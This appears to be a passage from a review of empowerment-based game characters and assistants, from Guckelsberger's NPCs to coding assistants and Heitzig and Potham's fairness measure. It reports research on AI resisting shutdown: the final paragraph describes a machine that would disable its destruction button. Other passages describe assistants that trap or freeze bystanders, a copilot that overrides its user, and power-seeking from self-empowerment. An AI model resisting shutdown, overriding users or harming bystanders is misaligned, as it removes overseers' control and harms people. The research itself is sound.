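Suppose, for illustration, that the three quantities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 bits. With the default weights, the left side is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.20, so the NPC heals. If the weight on its own empowerment falls to 0.1, the left side is only 0.11, and the NPC lets the player die. Guckelsberger and colleagues saw the same switch when they lowered that weight.

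Health-performance consistency reduces the penalty to the NPC in this arrangement. In the calculation, a player with one of four health points fails at three out of four actions, so the NPC has very little player empowerment to subtract.

In its summary of the research project behind this work, CORDIS says the antagonist would kill the player if it could, and would otherwise push or block them. The healing NPC is an exception, because it could have let the player die by doing nothing. Guckelsberger and colleagues call it a "super-villain" and list it among the character types that come from changing the weights. But it appeared with the same default weights as the opportunist, in a different level and with different abilities.

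The healing also shows that judging support by single acts is misleading. Anyone who watched only that turn would take the NPC for a companion, and measuring the player's empowerment over that turn alone would give the same impression, because healing leaves the player with more options than dying would. The harm is visible only when compared with what the player could do on the platform before the push. The painting teacher presents the opposite problem, since taking away a student's brushes looks hostile until the student has learned something. A fair test of support would have to follow the player for longer and compare the outcome with a game in which the NPC is absent or acts at random.

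### Striking from a distance

The third level tests whether the NPC can do harm from a distance. The player starts in a corridor covered by three turrets. The NPC starts in an open area on the other side of a wall, next to the triggers that fire the turrets. Both characters can shoot.

The NPC's own empowerment doesn't help it choose a trigger, because it can't perceive where the arrows land. The other two terms do help. An arrow that hits the player changes the player's health, which the player perceives, so transfer empowerment is highest on and around the trigger for the turret that can hit the player. The wound also lowers the player's empowerment. The NPC fires the correct turrets as the player passes, and waits between the triggers when the player is between turrets.

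As the player approaches the goal, which is near an opening in the wall, the NPC leaves the triggers and attacks directly, exposing itself to return fire. When the experimenters started it with one health point instead of two, it stayed in place and shot from there.

The NPC's aim depends on information that its sensor doesn't provide. Walls block perception in this game, but the rule takes the complete game state as input, including the player's position. The limits on perception apply only when the program works out which outcomes each character could tell apart. Many games give enemies such knowledge, but players may consider it cheating. A version restricted to what the NPC perceives might behave quite differently in this level.

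### A player who acts at random

As in the companion study, the NPC assumes that the player is equally likely to take any available action. This made the companion too wary of the player, and it probably makes the adversary not wary enough. A player with a clear shot will often take it, but if the player has six possible actions, the NPC puts the chance of a shot at one in six. The assumption can also make the NPC expect foolish moves, such as when it flies out over the lava and considers the player as likely to follow as to stay on the platform.

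Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that this is one-sided, because the NPC tries to survive but doesn't expect the player to do the same. They propose that the NPC should instead expect the player to maximize the player's own empowerment, which would still require no knowledge of the particular game. They consider it short-sighted to assume that the player wants to minimize the NPC's empowerment, because people may prefer to avoid enemies unless fighting helps them win.

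The proposal improves predictions for players at the edge of a lava field, because the NPC would no longer treat stepping in as likely. It is less convincing for the turret level, where the player has to go along a corridor to win. A player who cared only about keeping options open might avoid the corridor, so an NPC that assumed this could wait in the wrong place. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect the assumption to work best in games where progress brings more options, and this level is at least a partial exception. Computing time could rise or fall, because the NPC would have to calculate the player's empowerment after each possible move to predict the next one, but could then ignore the unlikely moves.

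They also see the player model as a way to adjust difficulty. A designer could make the NPC treat the player as a threat or as harmless, or add noise to its model of the game so that it becomes overconfident or hesitant. They did not test any of these adjustments.

### What became of the planned evaluation

The 2018 paper won a best-paper award at the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games, according to Guckelsberger's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). The paper ended with a plan to evaluate both the companion and the adversary quantitatively. Game-playing programs would control the player to remove the experimenters' bias. The researchers would measure how often the player reached the goal and how people experienced the game.

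Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), still describes the evidence for the two characters as "two qualitative, observational vignette studies". It also reports a think-aloud study, but that study concerned a different use of empowerment, predicting how players will experience a game.

The final report on the European project INTERCOGAM, published by CORDIS, makes stronger claims. It describes the coupled approach as applicable to a range of games "without much adaptation" and as having captured fairly intuitive notions of support and antagonism. The 2018 study supports the claim that the rule can cope with new abilities and level features. But both character studies used versions of the same dungeon crawler, so they are weak evidence that the approach works across a range of games. Towards its end, the project ran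 experiments with people on how empowerment relates to challenge and whether a robot with a different intrinsic motivation seemed warmer. These experiments did not test whether players could recognize or enjoy a coupled companion or adversary.

The Aalto University master's thesis from the previous section, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, carried out the part of the plan that needed no human players. The weights affected how often both the NPC and the player used their various actions, and the player's score dropped under the hostile setting. This drop is better evidence of antagonism than a set of chosen scenes. But it does not show that the NPC is believable or fun to play against, since an NPC that blocked every doorway could also lower the score.

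The study with human players seems never to have been published. Guckelsberger's Aalto University page lists selected publications up to 2026 and doesn't include one, although the selection could have left it out. Believability was one of the main aims of the 2018 work, and so far the only evidence for it is the researchers' own descriptions and videos.

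## From game companions to assistants for people

The companion's formula adds the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and the companion's influence on what the player perceives. Researchers who later applied the idea to machines that help people kept the term for the person's empowerment. They reversed or dropped the influence term, and most also left out the machine's own empowerment.

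### Three measures in place of Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots follow three ranked laws: do not harm people or let them come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argued that current robots cannot apply such laws, because even lawyers disagree about what words like "harm" mean. They proposed a measurement to stand in for each law:

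- Human empowerment replaces the first law. A robot that maximizes it protects the person and keeps out of the way.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment replaces the second. It measures how much the person's possible actions can change what the robot later perceives.
- Robot empowerment replaces the third, because a broken robot has none.

Salge and Polani meant these measures as secondary guidance for a robot that also has an ordinary job, and they did not claim to have a complete ethics for robots. They illustrated the measures with their own simulations and with scenes from the 2016 game. They trace the core of the robot idea, which is older than the game companion, to a 2014 workshop paper by Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment: A Route towards the Three Laws of Robotics*.

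### Why the transfer term changed direction

The 2016 companion scored higher when it could affect the player, whereas Salge and Polani's robot scores higher when the person can affect it. Both versions make the machine follow the person, but Salge and Polani had two reasons to prefer theirs.

One reason is that Salge and Polani think people should not have to adapt for the robot's benefit. A person's action can reach the robot's sensors directly, as when the person moves something the robot can see. It can also reach them through the robot's behaviour, when the robot sees the action, responds, and perceives the result. The robot can strengthen this second route by responding consistently. In one simulation the robot copied the person's movements whenever it had a clear view, and transfer empowerment was high wherever it could see the person from outside its shutdown distance. In the 2016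 direction, the second route runs through the person's behaviour instead, which the robot cannot redesign.

The other reason is that control over a shared part of the world is limited. In another simulation, the robot shuts down if the person comes too close. Just outside that distance, the person can decide where the robot ends up by stepping forward or holding back, so human-to-robot transfer empowerment is high. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall there, because it loses the control that the person gains. Rewarding a robot for its influence on the person therefore gives it a reason to take control away from the person.

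The direction of transfer makes a large difference under the companion's default weights. Suppose both characters can see a switch, only one can control it, and control is worth one bit. If the companion has control, the 2016 formula gives 0.3 for transfer plus 0.2 for the companion's own empowerment, a total of 0.5. If the player has control, the player's empowerment term also gives 0.5, so the companion has no reason to prefer either outcome. With the transfer term reversed, the player's control scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the companion's scores 0.2.

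The reversed term rewards any consistent response, not just obedience, so a robot that always goes left when the person points right scores as well as one that always goes right. Salge and Polani expect people to learn how the robot responds and to use their own movements as commands.

### How far ahead the robot looks

Salge and Polani warn that the results depend heavily on the lookahead. A robot with a short lookahead might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but it would not recognize the value of something that restricts people now and benefits them later, such as an environmental law. They consider human empowerment best suited to avoiding obstruction and immediate harm, unless researchers find ways to compute it over much longer periods.

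The lookahead also affects the choice of weights. Guckelsberger and colleagues had suggested ranking the three terms strictly and using the lower ones only to break ties. Salge and Polani object that some action will nearly always raise human empowerment slightly, so the other two terms would almost never count. In their example, a robot must either scratch one person or allow every robot on earth to be destroyed. A strict ranking forbids the scratch, even though losing the robots would later deprive people of far more help and protection.

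They conjecture that a long enough lookahead would make the other two terms unnecessary, because a robot that foresaw people's future need for help would preserve itself and stay responsive for their sake. This is plausible, but nobody could yet do the long-range calculation it requires.

### Adding human empowerment to an ordinary reward

Yuqing Du and colleagues, including Polani, cite both the companion paper and the reversal in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment". They use neither transfer term. Their assistant learns by trial and error to maximize this reward:

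R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human, and E_human is the human's empowerment. R_original is an ordinary reward, which might penalize collisions, and c_emp sets the weight of the empowerment term. The assistant's own empowerment is not needed to keep it safe, because the ordinary reward can do that. In both tests the assistant could always affect the human's situation, which may be why no term was needed to keep it close to the human.

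The first test compared the method with goal inference, in which an assistant estimates a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them reach it. Blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but not see the person's goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials for each arrangement. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in successful trials in parentheses.

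| Method | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |

Goal inference was faster, but it was reliable only with a short and correct list of goals. When it failed, the assistant had put a block on the cell the person wanted, and the simulated person waited beside it without giving any further clue until time ran out. A real person would probably have protested or tried something else, so the 50% may exaggerate the weakness of goal inference.

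In the second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. Du and colleagues believe this was the first test of empowerment-based assistance with real people. A "copilot" program could override the player's controls. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on the ordinary reward and 50 with one trained with an added empowerment bonus. The bonus raised the average landing success rate from 17% to 33%. Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher for leaving them in control, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

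This copilot had more information about the goal than the method's description suggests. Its ordinary reward during training depended on landing at the designated site, although it could not observe where that site was.

Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so the program simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. This is a rough substitute, because the variance can be higher when an agent has fewer options. For example, if an agent can reach only the two ends of a line marked from 0 to 10, its empowerment is 1 bit, and the variance of its final position is 25 when both ends are equally likely. If it can reach all 11 marks, its empowerment rises to log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, but the variance is only 10 when all marks are equally likely. Random disturbances can also raise the variance, whereas they lower empowerment.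 Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes the noise is weak and the same everywhere.

The bonus had to have a small weight, and they used 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without ever landing, which they attribute to an excessive preference for stability. Landing also ends the round, so the copilot can't earn any further bonus. The 2016 formula had a similar problem in theory, since winning could end the player's options, but here the conflict between keeping options open and reaching a goal appeared in practice.

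### Measuring what people do instead of what they could do

Vivek Myers and colleagues tried to make the method work in more complicated settings. Their paper, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, builds on *AvE* and does not cite the 2016 companion paper, so its connection with the companion is indirect. It keeps only the person's term and changes what that term measures:

Effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

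I is the mutual information between the person's action a_t at time t and a later state s⁺, given the current state s_t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later times. The formula doesn't maximize over possible behaviour, so the measure depends on what people actually do and can be learned from examples of their behaviour. In the first section's corridor example, a character who always walks east has 2.32 bits of ordinary empowerment but zero effective empowerment, because an action that never varies carries no information.

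The assistant learns by comparing two predictions of the future, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that ignores it. Neural networks learn to make both predictions by distinguishing states that came next from states drawn from other moments. If the predictions differ a lot, the person's action affected the outcome, and the assistant receives a high reward for that situation.

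Myers and colleagues also proved that, if the lookahead is long enough, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. The result does not cover one particular person whose goal lies along a path with few options.

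In tests with simulated people, the new method did about as well as *AvE* on a grid with two blocks and much better on grids with more. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for an assistant acting at random, 39.2 for one that inferred the person's reward, and 5.1 for *AvE*. This is good evidence that the new method scales better than *AvE*, but the study did not include real people.

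Myers and colleagues, who gave the example of the family with a child, think this conflict with people's goals may be the main risk of the approach. They also warn that someone has to decide whom to empower, and that reversing the sign of the empowerment term would produce a tool for handicapping political opponents. The same reversal turned the game companion into an adversary.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

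Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, where they trained assistants that suggest how to continue a piece of code. The paper builds on *AvE* and the 2024 work but does not cite the companion paper.

Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice. During training, a language model estimates the probability of each continuation of an existing program, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. An action's influence on the future can't exceed its unpredictability, so a programmer who types boilerplate has little empowerment to lose. But an unpredictable action may also have little influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant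 would leave it to the programmer.

The method nearly tripled the average success rate on competition problems with a simulated programmer, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try it alongside an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Of these, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were roughly half as long.

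The study shows that people liked a more restrained assistant. It does not show how much of this was due to empowerment, because the assistant used for comparison had no training for the task and wrote longer suggestions. The training examples also came from another language model, used in place of human programmers.

Ellis and colleagues leave out the machine's own empowerment because, they warn, an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent. This concern did not arise in the game. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also omits the transfer term. Its "altruistic" agents maximize another agent's empowerment directly, not their influence on that agent.

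### When helping one person disempowers another

Each of these assistants serves one person, as the companion did. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. They cite the 2016 companion paper as an example of empowerment improving coordination among agents, and they drew on *AvE* for their test grids.

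Each test used a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walked to their goals, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer and serve the user's goal. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment when the assistant was trained with its empowerment when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment.

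| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. In others, it built a bottleneck, trapped the bystander in a corner, or froze the bystander whenever the user was near.

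The study counts any loss, however small, so if training had no systematic effect on bystanders, about half of the layouts might still show a loss by chance. A rate of 43% or 56% alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. An assistant acting at random may also free a trapped bystander by accident, which makes a trained assistant that leaves the boxes alone look harmful by comparison. The gap between 27% and 96% is much stronger evidence, because the layouts and abilities were the same and only the assistant's objective differed.

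Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already assumed that the bystander moved at random. This explanation is doubtful because Salge and Polani found that unpredictable neighbours lower an agent's empowerment, so freezing the bystander could well help the user.

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, alongside the user's. The 2016 paper on creative agents already allowed for several agents with separate weights. Yang and colleagues tried equal weights on 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also made the user significantly less successful. No calculation can determine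 how much of the user's success to give up, and with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

The most thorough revision so far is theoretical. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite Salge and Polani's robot proposal but replace channel capacity altogether. They object that it ignores people's goals and mistakes and gives no way to combine the power of several people. Their measure of one person's power is

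I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g the person might have. C_g is the person's chance of attaining that goal, discounted for delay and based on a model of how people really behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 to reward reliability, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can attain for certain give log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

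The machine still doesn't guess which goal the person has, but it no longer offers as many options as possible. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the intended option as any other given option. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a best menu size of nine. The person would then choose correctly only 10 times in 18, or 56% of the time. Many people would find that too error-prone, so the revised measure may still give too little weight to mistakes.

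Heitzig and Potham's machine handles goals that close off options better than a machine that only preserves options, which might never carry out an irreversible order. Theirs would delay to check for a mistake but eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. In their example, people err 10% of the time and each step of delay discounts success by 1%. The best policy is to ask for confirmation once, which by their formula raises the person's discounted chance of success from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly.

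When the measure covers several people, it gives the most weight to those with the least power. At one setting, no gain in anyone else's power can make up for taking away a person's last bit of power. Bystanders would therefore count automatically, provided the machine recognized them and modelled them correctly. Heitzig and Potham have not tested any of this in experiments.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, warns that training assistants for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine users' empowerment in the long run. The study uses "empowerment" in its everyday sense, but the concern resembles Salge and Polani's caveat about short lookaheads.

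Taking a longer view can also lead a machine to resist permanent shutdown. Heitzig and Potham's formula contains no term for the machine's own power, yet they show that in a simple model the machine would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. This supports Salge and Polani's conjecture that self-preservation can follow from concern for human empowerment alone. Designers therefore can't rule out such resistance just by leaving the machine's own empowerment out of the formula.
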